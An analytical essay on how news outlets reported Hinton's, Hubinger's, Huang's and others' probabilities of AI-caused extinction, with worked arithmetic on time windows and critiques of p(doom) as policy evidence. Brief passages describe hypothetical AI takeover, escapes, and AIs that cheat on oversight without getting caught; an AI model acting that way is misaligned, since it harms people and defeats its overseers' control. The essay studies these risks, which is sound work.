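### How Axios used Hinton's range

Axios published several pieces about the affair on 9 September. The most relevant to Hinton, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, aimed to explain to people who had never heard of p(doom) why AI researchers talk like this. It reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, but countered that influential figures had been saying the same for years. Its first example was Hinton, who "has estimated a 10%–20% chance that AI causes human extinction". Its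 next examples were Elon Musk and Dario Amodei.

The sentence about Hinton has no time window and no hedge. Axios could easily have included the hedge, since Hinton had repeated his "wild guess" on CNN less than a month before Coxon resigned. Axios quoted that remark on 9 September in its explainer on how AI could kill everyone, along with the warning that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In the first piece, Axios instead told readers that researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, which wrongly suggests that a method for calculating it exists.

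The missing time window did more damage, because Axios was using Hinton's estimate to support Hubinger's. Newspapers had reported Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in December 2024 as a risk over 30 years. If the danger were the same every year, the risk over the first ten years would be

1 − 0.9^(1/3) = 3.5%

at the lower end of his range and

1 − 0.8^(1/3) = 7.2%

at the upper end. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" within ten years is well above both. On the version that Hinton accepted in Geneva in 2025, which was 20 percent over 20 years, the ten-year risk comes to 10.6 percent, and the two men nearly agree. Whether Hinton was evidence that Hubinger held an ordinary view depends on which of Hinton's windows one uses, and Axios printed neither.

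Amodei's entry has a similar problem, since his 25 percent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which needn't mean that everybody dies. Axios at least kept his wording. The article's list of influential figures includes no sceptic, although the explainer quoted LeCun.

Further down, the article explains what such a number might mean to the person who says it, which very few news reports of these figures have done. It says that a 10 percent p(doom) inside a lab "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", but that almost nobody outside would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

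It was right to explain that the figure is "shorthand for uncertainty", and the same is true of Hinton's, as he had all but said on CNN. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is smaller than it sounds. If the head of safety thinks the chance of a crash is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, she is very uncertain, but her best single figure is 10 percent, and a sensible passenger still gets off. Hubinger also wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly" believe in the danger, which is hard to read as a thought experiment.

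The Boeing comparison places the danger in the next generation of aircraft and treats today's flights as fairly safe, which matches Hubinger's remark about present models. But it leaves out that Boeing could base a figure of one in ten on test flights and earlier crashes, while the AI researchers have no comparable evidence.

Many people outside the labs heard something much harsher than uncertainty. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people". Axios' morning piece had said that such "vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise" and that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. The second statement was a little too reassuring, since Marks, whom the piece had just quoted, thought extinction could come within a few years.

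### Hinton on Newsnight

That Wednesday evening Hinton appeared on the BBC's current affairs programme Newsnight. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether he agreed with Hubinger that the risk of AI wiping everyone out in the next ten years was above 10 percent. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), he said that this was extremely difficult to estimate because "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us". He then said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

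凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) gives a longer account, taken from Business Insider. Derbyshire was taken aback that Hinton more or less agreed with the Anthropic researcher. Hinton told her it would be silly to say the chance was only 1 percent. He also said the period had shortened from 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, to perhaps ten years or even less, and that other people expected it much sooner.

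Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" after Derbyshire proposed the figure, as Nicholas Thompson had proposed 20 percent in Geneva. A person could also find 5 or 25 percent not unreasonable, and Hinton might well have given the same answer if Derbyshire had said 20. From that answer and his remark about 1 percent, viewers could tell roughly how low an estimate would have to be for him to object, but not how high.

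After the exchange, Hinton's support for Hubinger could also be counted twice. On Wednesday, Axios cited Hinton to show that Hubinger's estimate was established. That evening, Derbyshire put the estimate to Hinton, who found it reasonable. Semafor published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) on Thursday morning. Readers of both articles could take them for two separate endorsements of Hubinger's figure, but both came from Hinton, who had just said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

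The second pioneer in Semafor's headline was Paul Christiano, who had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent in 2023 and was now joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. Semafor quoted him as warning that "Most people could die" but left out his two conditions. In the version Axios printed, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if that happens, most people could die. Semafor also quoted Hinton's 10 percent estimate without its ten-year time frame or his caveat that "nobody really knows".

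Yoshua Bengio also commented, without giving a percentage. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), 董's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that he had responded to Coxon's resignation on 9 September by saying that scientists inside the labs often notice risks months before a model's release, and that the public needs to hear from them. Two days later he wrote in a blog post that today's systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm. He also worried that companies' attempts to fix misbehaviour might just be selecting the AIs that cheat without getting caught. Readers could check or dispute all of these claims, unlike the 10 percent estimate.

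The press gave Hinton's reasons more space as the month went on. On 16 September he spoke at the senators' briefing, and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, drew on an interview with the Atlantic in which Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He suggested that a moderately clever AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really clever one would understand that nobody meant this, but it might still take control, because that is often how to get things done.

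### How "10 percent" became "above 10 percent"

Derbyshire asked Hinton about a chance *greater than* 10 percent, and he answered about a chance *of* 10 percent. Within hours, reporters were attributing the "greater than" to Hinton. The News International wrote that he had told the BBC of "over a 10% probability", then quoted his actual words a few lines later. Wallstreetcn's summary at the top of 董's article states that Hinton puts the probability above 10 percent within ten years, but the body reports that he called 10 percent "not unreasonable".

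On 15 October, 凤凰网 carried an article by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 under a headline that translates as "Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang: the probability of AI wiping out humanity is 10% to 20%". The article quotes Hinton as saying on Newsnight that the probability within ten years is "above 10%". It never mentions that he called 10 percent not unreasonable, so its readers couldn't catch the mistake, as readers of The News International could by reading on.

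| Report | Hinton's figure from Newsnight | "Nobody knows" | Time window | Reports that the window has shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, 10 September | 10% is "not unreasonable" | No | None | No |
| The News International, 10 September | "Over" 10%, then the real quotation | Yes | Ten years | No |
| 凤凰网, 11 September | 10% is not an outrageous estimate | Yes | Ten years or less | Yes |
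| 董, mid-September | Above 10% in the summary, 10% in the text | Partly ("extremely hard" to estimate) | Ten years | No |
| 凤凰网, 15 October | "Above 10%" | Not for this remark | Ten years | No |
| 桌面好物集 (2026), in *辛顿说AI有10%概率灭绝人类，这数字咋来的啊？*, 1 December | 10% | Yes | None | No |

Hinton didn't say "above 10 percent," and the phrase presents his polite answer about Hubinger's number as a forecast of his own. The mistake is small, and the figure may even be closer to what he thinks, given his public range and his private estimate.

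The headlines varied more than the articles. The News International asked, "Could AI really kill humans within a decade?" 凤凰网's September headline translates roughly as "AI disaster is getting closer, and a 10% chance of wiping out humanity is not alarmism". "Not alarmism" is firmer than "not unreasonable", and Derbyshire hadn't accused anyone of alarmism.

None of these headlines announced that Hinton had lowered his estimate, though editors could have reported a drop from "10 to 20 percent" to "10 percent". In December 2024 several had reported the opposite change as a rise. Editors were right to be more cautious this time, since Hinton was commenting on a figure within his usual range, but the same caution would have ruled out the 2024 headlines. The Chinese site DoNews still reported the rise in the summary line of its copy of the October article, stating that Hinton's 10 percent of 2023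 "has now become" 10 to 20 percent.

The headline of the last article in the table is a question about where Hinton's 10 percent came from, which few of the others addressed. The article answers it well, explaining that no laboratory or paper produced the figure, that Hinton has said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and that he uses the number to convey that the risk is too large to ignore. According to a note at the end, AI wrote the article from public information. The article changed the car that might roll over in Hinton's comparison to a bus, and it left out the ten years.

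### Ten percent over thirty years and over ten

Hinton's 10 percent of 2023, as Kevin Roose reported it, covered 30 years. On Newsnight, Hinton found a 10 percent chance within ten years not unreasonable. To compare the two, assume that the danger is the same every year and call the yearly risk *r*. Humanity gets through *n* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, and a total risk of 10 percent means that this equals 0.9. So

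*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*).

A 10 percent probability of extinction works out to about 0.35 percent a year over 30 years, and about 1.05 percent a year over ten. The yearly risk triples although the headline figure is the same. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from about 28 million a year to about 84 million.

It also works the other way. If a yearly risk of 1.05 percent continued for the full 30 years of the 2023 estimate, the total would be

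1 − 0.9^3 = 27.1%.

A reporter could have converted Hinton's new ten-year estimate to 30 years and written that 10 percent had become 27 since 2023, but only by assuming that the danger is spread evenly, which it probably isn't. Most people who worry about extinction expect the risk to be highest around the time AI overtakes people, and it may fall if people survive that. The 30-year total could therefore still be 10 percent, with nearly all of it in the first ten years. In that case the chance of extinction would be the same, but people would have less time to prepare.

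There is also some doubt about what Hinton's ten years refer to. In the quoted words, he doesn't say what he used to think was 30 to 50 years away. 凤凰网 paraphrases the ten years as the period in which the disaster could happen. But in 2023, after leaving Google, he used the same figures for when AI could become smarter than people, saying in an interview that TechPowerUp quoted, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away."

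On Newsnight he was therefore probably describing, at least in part, how soon he expects AI to overtake people. His view of how dangerous it will be at that point may not have changed at all. As an invented example, suppose he has always thought that smarter-than-human AI would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. In 2023 he gave it an even chance of arriving within 30 years, and in 2026 an even chance of arriving within ten. Both times the total is

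0.5 × 20% = 10%.

On this reading, the yearly risk over the next ten years has still risen, but only because of timing. A government that had hoped to spend 15 years negotiating a treaty would need to know this more than whether the total risk was 10 or 12 percent.

Of the six articles in the table, only 凤凰网's September article, which followed Business Insider, reported the shorter window, and its headline conveyed it with "getting closer". None of the six worked out a yearly risk or pointed out that the same 10 percent had once covered 30 years. Five weeks later, the October article on the same site gave the 10 to 20 percent as a risk over "the next few decades".

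## The figures as a target for critics

Almost as soon as Hubinger posted his 10 percent estimate, a British politician cited it in a letter to the prime minister. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, had objected to this use of such numbers two years earlier. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in late July 2024, they argued that governments owe people a reason for limiting what they may do, and that nobody could give one for any particular percentage. Their example was a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people heavily to guard against a speculative danger. They did not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using forecasts they found helpful.

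Two critics wrote that if they predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They thought people forget to ask for it when the prediction is about AI because most percentages come from some kind of method, and people naturally assume that these do too.

### No cases, no theory, no record

One way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Someone has to decide which cases are similar enough, and this choice affects the estimate more when the event is more unusual. For car accidents, it might change the estimate by 20 percent. For Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock listed several possible reference classes, including failed negotiations and withdrawals from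 international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Hinton's argument from the baby and its mother has the same problem, because one example can't produce a percentage without a count of the cases that went the other way.

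Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases, so they can work out how often a very large asteroid should hit, though nobody has seen one do so. LeCun's comparison of AI with an asteroid had such a theory behind only the asteroid side. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when human-level systems will arrive by estimating how many computations a human brain performs. The assumptions behind that prediction are much shakier, and they have no bearing on whether people would lose control.

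Bengio chose the inputs to his 2023 formula using his own judgement, so they are guesses, even though the formula looks like a theory. The formula is useful because it makes those guesses easier to dispute.

That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, with money on offer for success. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

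| | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of a worried expert and an unworried superforecaster differ by a factor of at least 100, and hardly anyone changed their mind. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anybody might come up with. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Hinton's public range is around the experts' 75th percentile, but over a shorter period.

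Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's good record justifies trusting an estimate of extinction risk given without reasons. Someone's excellent record on elections, they argue, would be no reason to believe their announcement that aliens were about to land. They add that a record can't show who exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that F would score better than G, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

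Those numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so that luck swamps the small gap between them, and because only one question in a hundred is about an event rarer than 1 percent. A better test is easy to design. Ask two people about the same 300 unlikely events, where one says 1 percent every time and the other says one in a million. If 1 percent were right, the chance that none of the 300 happened would be

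0.99^300 = 4.9%,

so a quiet record would count heavily against the first person. Exaggeration about rare events can be caught, then, by anyone patient enough to ask 300 suitable questions. It still wouldn't settle much about AI, because the 300 events wouldn't resemble human extinction.

### Do the estimates run high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the numbers are inflated as well as unreliable. They argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that a high p(doom) can show commitment to a group. They also point to the logarithmic scoring rule, which forecasting sites favor because it is strict. It gives an infinite penalty to a person who says 0 percent about something that then happens, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster will rationally choose the higher end of the range.

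Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The best answer under the scoring rule is the average, 5.05 percent. That looks alarmist beside 0.1 percent, but it is the correct probability of the event given what the forecaster believes, so the scoring rule doesn't really introduce a bias.

Selection bias is a better argument, though it explains survey results better than it explains the views of the three pioneers. All three spent their careers on neural networks when few others believed in the approach. If that background made people fear AI, LeCun would fear it too, but he does not.

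### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The quickest reply came on 5 August 2024 from the podcast Doom Debates. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), its host accused Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign one without a reference class. This slightly misses Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since they accept that people can have such beliefs and deny only that a government can use them to justify a law.

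But there is a stronger Bayesian reply, which is that a government can't avoid the numbers by declining to state them. Suppose a British government could spend £1 billion on something that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that it valued the lives of its 70 million people at £2 million each. The spending is worthwhile if the risk is above

£1 billion / (0.1 × 70 million × £2 million) = 0.007%.

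A minister who refuses because nobody knows the risk makes the same decision as one who is confident that it is below one in 14,000. The weak part of the calculation is "a tenth", because nobody can say how far a given measure would reduce the risk, for the same reasons that nobody can say how large the risk is. Spending money on research is also easier to justify to the public than bans, which were what worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

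A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty weakened both sides' claims. The essay had said that restrictive policies were unnecessary and also "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That too is a claim about probability, with no more cases or theory to support it than Hinton's. I think the commenter was right about that sentence, but the objection doesn't undermine the rest of the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, which is fairly close to Bengio's view that people can act sensibly without an exact figure.

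Two weeks later, Molly Hickman published *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and disclosed this at the top of the post. Hickman found "a lot of incongruities and fictions" in the essay and argued that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. According to the post's machine-written summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, this is partly because numerical forecasts provide accountability by letting people track who is usually right about AI progress, and partly because they complement scenario planning.

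Critics can hold forecasters to account when their predictions come due. They cannot do this with Hinton's 10 percent chance of extinction, but they have done it with his 2016 forecast about radiologists, which became the main argument against him ten years later.

### The case against the press

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, blames the outlets. In her Freethink essay *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites a June 2023 Time cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted, and a headline about evil robots that would rise up "like the Terminator".

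She also cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023, which found that just 13 percent of headlines were about positive uses of AI. The figure shows that the coverage was gloomy, but not how much of the gloom was about extinction, since the other 87 percent would also include headlines about exam cheating or lost jobs.

Her evidence about readers is better. Steve Rose of the Guardian wrote, in a tweet he later deleted, that his piece on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as his piece on best cases. Ian Hogarth's warning about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. A third example is Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which a Microsoft executive described as one of the most-read stories in the history of The New York Times. That story was about a chatbot that tried to break up a marriage, not about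 extinction. Editors plainly had a reason to run frightening stories. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, also gave her a less cynical reason, saying that stories praising a company's AI hold nobody to account.

None of this evidence is about accuracy, and an outlet can give a figure prominence and still report it accurately. DY365 put Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in its headline in December 2024 and was also the most accurate of the outlets that covered the *Today* interview.

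Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters seldom mention who funds work on existential risk from AI. She holds three rich donors to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for hundreds of organisations in the field. Effective altruists try to direct money to where it does the most good, and many consider AI one of the most important causes. Reporters should say where a campaign group's money comes from when they quote it. The funding explains much less about Hinton, who doesn't appear in her essay and changed his mind while working for Google.

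She suggests that for every frightening story, reporters should ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. These are good questions, and reporters could just as well ask them about people who say there is nothing to fear.

### Zero percent

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies the chips for much of the AI industry and has become the most valuable company in the world as demand for them has grown. Huang had been dismissing extinction for months before anyone asked him about Hinton's figure. In July 2026, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". On 18 September CBS released part of an interview in which he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world.

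A literal zero is a much bolder claim than 10 percent. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, so odds of zero stay at zero, and somebody who really held this view would not change it even if an AI took over the power grid. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of zero also receives an unlimited penalty if the event happens. Huang presumably meant his zero as people do when they say there's no chance of rain. But he gave no basis for it, and in the same interview he objected that the warnings of doom were not grounded in science.

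In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, an article for The Next Web, Dina (2026) points out that Huang's earlier remark, that apocalyptic predictions weren't grounded in science, was a claim about evidence, while 0 percent is a claim about probability. Dina adds that "Zero is a strong number" and that the AI labs themselves don't use it.

Other outlets questioned this less. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, for Fox Business, puts the 0 percent and the complaint about science in one sentence of the summary line, apparently without seeing anything odd in combining them. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, for Fortune, printed one after the other. Fortune's summary line also left out 2030 and said Huang gave a 0 percent chance of "AI doomsday". CBS kept the figure out of both the headline and the summary of *Nvidia's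 Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).

The 2030 limit makes a large difference. Suppose Hinton's 10 to 20 percent covers 30 years and the danger is the same every year. From Huang's interview to the end of 2029 is about 3.3 years, and the risk over that period would be

1 − 0.9^(3.3/30) = 1.2%

at the lower end of the range and 2.4 percent at the upper. Huang's 0 percent and Hinton's 10 to 20 sound like opposite extremes, but on these assumptions they are one or two points apart over the same period. A reader of Fortune's summary line would have no way of knowing that.

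Hong supplied what Weiss-Blatt had asked for. Huang had told CBS that the people stirring up fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he didn't know what their motives were. Hong's article points out how much the demand for AI has raised Nvidia's market value. Neither side's motives show how probable extinction is.

### The radiologists

On 23 September The New York Times published Ezra Klein's podcast interview with Huang, in which Klein asked about Hinton's estimate. As Scribner reported for Axios, Huang answered, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science. It's not grounded on research." He called such predictions "hurtful" because they could scare young people away from college, and added that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes another line, "All of his predictions have been wrong.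 Enough predictions."

Huang was referring to Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*, Hinton expected AI to recognise images better than radiologists by 2021, and concluded that nobody should still be training for the job.

Hinton's forecast was wrong on timing, as he has admitted, but roughly right on direction. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI is now used in nearly every area of radiology, and the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports Huang as saying that AI can analyse scans at a level beyond human ability. Hinton's advice was bad, however, because the number of radiologists has risen and there is still a shortage of them. According to The Decoder, he has since conceded that he gave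 too much weight to image analysis.

Huang gives a good explanation of what went wrong. Reading images is a radiologist's task, but the purpose of the job is to diagnose and look after patients. When reading got faster, hospitals could handle more patients and wanted more doctors.

His account of the forecast itself is less reliable. OncoDaily reports that he cited the comment about image recognition on Joe Rogan's podcast. In 快科技's report of the September interview, he says Hinton predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years and called for medical schools to stop admitting students immediately, which would have left the world short of surgeons too. Some of that may come from translation.

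Bolt (2026) had already used Hinton's prediction about radiologists to challenge the extinction figure. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* appeared on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September, the day after Hinton's appearance on Newsnight.

"All of his predictions" is an exaggeration. Hinton bet on neural networks for decades, and Nvidia owes much of its present value to his having been right. He has also underestimated AI's progress, since he used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. A forecaster who has overestimated progress once and underestimated it once may well be wrong about extinction, but that record doesn't show whether 10 percent is too high or too low.

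Huang also argued both that the 10 percent has no research behind it and that Hinton's forecasting record is poor, and these arguments are hard to reconcile. The first is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. 快科技 attributes a fuller version to Huang, without quotation marks, in which no peer-reviewed work or tested mathematical model supports the figure and a famous scientist's intuition misleads the public because it carries authority. But Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that skill at forecasting one kind of event shows nothing about skill at forecasting a very different kind. If they are right, Hinton's record neither supports nor weakens his figure.

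Hinton's forecast about radiologists was broadly right about what the machines would learn to do and wrong about what would happen to people as a result. His case for a high risk of extinction has the same two parts, that AI will overtake us and that this may well be fatal. His mistake about radiologists is still a reason to be more suspicious of the second part. The cases differ, though, because hospitals had years to adjust and nobody's survival depended on the forecast. Hinton told the Guardian in October that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance."

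### "Societal collapse"

Scribner's article reports that Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "causes societal collapse". The article links Hinton's name to the CNN interview of 12 August, in which Phil Mattingly said that AI "will wipe out humanity". Either Klein softened the wording or Scribner did when paraphrasing the question, and only the recording would show which. The figure appeared in several more versions in the following weeks.

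| Report | What the figure is a chance of | Figure | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 12 August | Wiping out humanity | 10–20% | None |
| Scribner, 23 September | Societal collapse | 10–20% in the question, 10% in Huang's answer | None |
| 快科技, 28 September | The end of human civilisation, and further down the destruction of humanity | About 10% | None |
| 凤凰网, 15 October | Human extinction | 10–20% | The next few decades |
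| Constantin, 16 October | Wiping out humanity | 10–20% | The coming decades |

Like "catastrophe", "collapse" makes 10 to 20 percent a milder claim than "extinction" does. Referring to collapse also weakens Huang's objection, because societies have collapsed many times and historians could begin by counting those cases, whereas humans have never gone extinct. An estimate for collapse might be poor but still have some basis.

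Scribner then helpfully reminds readers, under the words "Reality check", that Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN in August. So Huang was attacking the figure for a weakness that Hinton himself had pointed out six weeks earlier. Scribner doesn't tell readers that Huang had given a probability of his own on CBS five days before.

### The bus

Hinton replied in an interview with Leyland Cecco that the Guardian published on 13 October. He thought Huang, and others who share Huang's view, were "all wrong", according to 凤凰网, which makes the two men about equally sweeping. He wasn't predicting anything specific, he said, but pointing to a serious risk. In the English wording that Constantin quotes, nobody who had been told of "a 10% possibility of a bus crashing" would board it. (In 凤凰网's version the vehicle is a 车, which can be a car or a bus, so the AI-written article in December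 that mentioned a bus had not changed his comparison after all.)

Many people who saw the headlines missed the explanation. On the day of the interview, Common Dreams published *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) and IBTimes UK published *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026). Both accurately reported his opinion of the president. 凤凰网 instead dismissed his remarks about billionaires as not the main point and gave the main point, in bold, as a 10 to 20 percent probability of extinction. His statement that he wasn't predicting anything comes several paragraphs later.

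If the number is only a signal, Huang was attacking a forecast that Hinton never meant to make. But Hinton's bus comparison still depends on a probability. Every bus has some chance of crashing, and people get on because the chance is tiny. They would refuse at 10 percent because that is far above the level people tolerate, so the comparison holds only if the risk from AI is also far above that level, even if it isn't exactly 10 percent. Most people would probably refuse at 1 percent too, so the comparison needs a risk of at least about 1 percent.

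Hinton's estimate is still a forecast, and a critic is entitled to ask what it rests on. Half the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent or less. Huang could have asked Hinton why he was so sure they were wrong, but instead complained that nobody had derived the 10 percent by research. That was true, and Hinton had already said so. The lack of research doesn't justify saying "Enough predictions", and it certainly doesn't justify an estimate of 0 percent.

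Hinton also loses something if "10 to 20 percent" just means "serious". In that case the figure did not rise in 2024, nobody can rank it against Bengio's 20 percent, and interviewers have no reason to keep asking for it. But he has also treated it as an estimate, telling METR that he reached it by lowering his private figure to allow for other people's opinions. He seems to want a number that is firm enough to frighten people but too loose for anyone to ask how he got it, which isn't really possible.

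The comparison also leaves out the purpose of the journey. A patient whose heart disease has a 40 percent chance of killing them may sensibly accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. Huang expects a great deal from AI, so he might reasonably accept a higher risk than Hinton would. But a patient chooses only for themselves, whereas the people building superintelligence would be choosing for everybody, including those who would rather not take the risk.

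On the day the interview appeared, Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter with about 400 other scientists. According to Constantin, the signatories want a new international organisation to write rules for containing models with hacking abilities and to keep a record of escapes. Neither request depends on an estimate of the probability of extinction. The record would also begin to supply the countable past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. It could replace one of the guesses in a calculation like Bengio's with a measured rate, though it wouldn't give a probability of extinction.

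## What experiments show about readers and reported probabilities

Hinton says he gives his percentage to convey a serious risk, so it matters how people interpret it. In September 2026 Axios reported that people outside the labs were increasingly hearing such warnings "as a safety alarm". That was a reporter's impression, and nobody seems to have tested it by telling one group of readers that a famous scientist puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, telling another 10 to 20 percent, and giving a third no figure. Psychologists have tested parts of the question on other topics, and a few researchers have tested AI warnings without varying the number.

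### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25 percent, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45 percent. The typical answers differed by 20 points, or 36 percent of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

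Anchoring has been replicated more reliably than many findings in psychology. When 36 laboratories tried to reproduce 13 well-known results with 6,344 people, they succeeded with ten, including anchoring. Experiments on how anchoring affects what people will pay have given less consistent results, though the effect generally appeared across different procedures and participants in a later set of tests.

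The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel gave people no information about Africa. Timothy Wilson and his colleagues also studied arbitrary anchors, but Hinton's figure isn't arbitrary. A reader who has never thought about the subject may be learning something when they hear that a Nobel laureate says 10 to 20 percent and raise their own estimate from 2 percent to 8. To call that anchoring, an experimenter would have to show that the figure moves people further than it should. Tversky and Kahneman also asked for an answer straight after the spin, whereas newspaper readers rarely have to produce a number.

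### "Has your 10 percent changed?"

Journalists also read headlines about these estimates, and some later interview the people who made them. On *Today*, Hinton was asked whether his views had changed and answered with a range that began at his old figure. This could be a case of anchoring, but only if a different old figure would have led him to a different answer. If the newspapers of 2023 had printed 3 percent, for example, he would have had to say something like "3 to 8" in 2024 while believing the same things about AI. A well-prepared interviewer will look up a guest's last estimate and ask about it, and a guest who repeats it may simply still agree with it.

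The interviews don't show whether interviewers' numbers influenced Hinton's estimates. He gave METR the same range six months before *Today*, so it didn't come from the BBC, though he may have anchored on his own 10 percent. He later accepted 20 percent from an interviewer in Geneva and 10 percent from another on *Newsnight*. He may have been agreeing with whatever number he heard, but the Geneva figure covered twice as many years, so someone with a fixed opinion could have accepted both.

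Researchers do not seem to have tested interviewers directly. They could give journalists the same notes on an invented scientist, vary only the scientist's earlier estimate, and count how many base a question on it.

### A poll that quoted 5 percent

The closest thing to a test of a stated figure is informal. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, the project behind the survey of AI researchers, describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

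The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, although campaigners often use it. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction. Their own first answers had averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11, so for many of them the news was that experts were less worried than they were. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* made this point, and wanted to see the poll repeated with Hinton, Bengio and Musk as the experts, and with LeCun as a comparison at the low end.

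On this reading, a headline with Hinton's figure would frighten some readers and reassure others. If it pulled everyone's estimate 36 percent of the way towards 15 percent, as the wheel pulled estimates towards its own numbers, an estimate of 11 percent would rise to about 12 and one of 24 percent would fall to about 21.

The evidence is thin. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and it spread 500 people over eleven arguments, about 45 each, so a few people could change an argument's ranking. Participants also rated the control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

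Two other results raise more doubt about measurements of the public's p(doom). People gave substantially lower answers when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem acceptable. And in the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. A sceptic's reply in an article might affect readers more than whether the article reports 10 or 20 percent.

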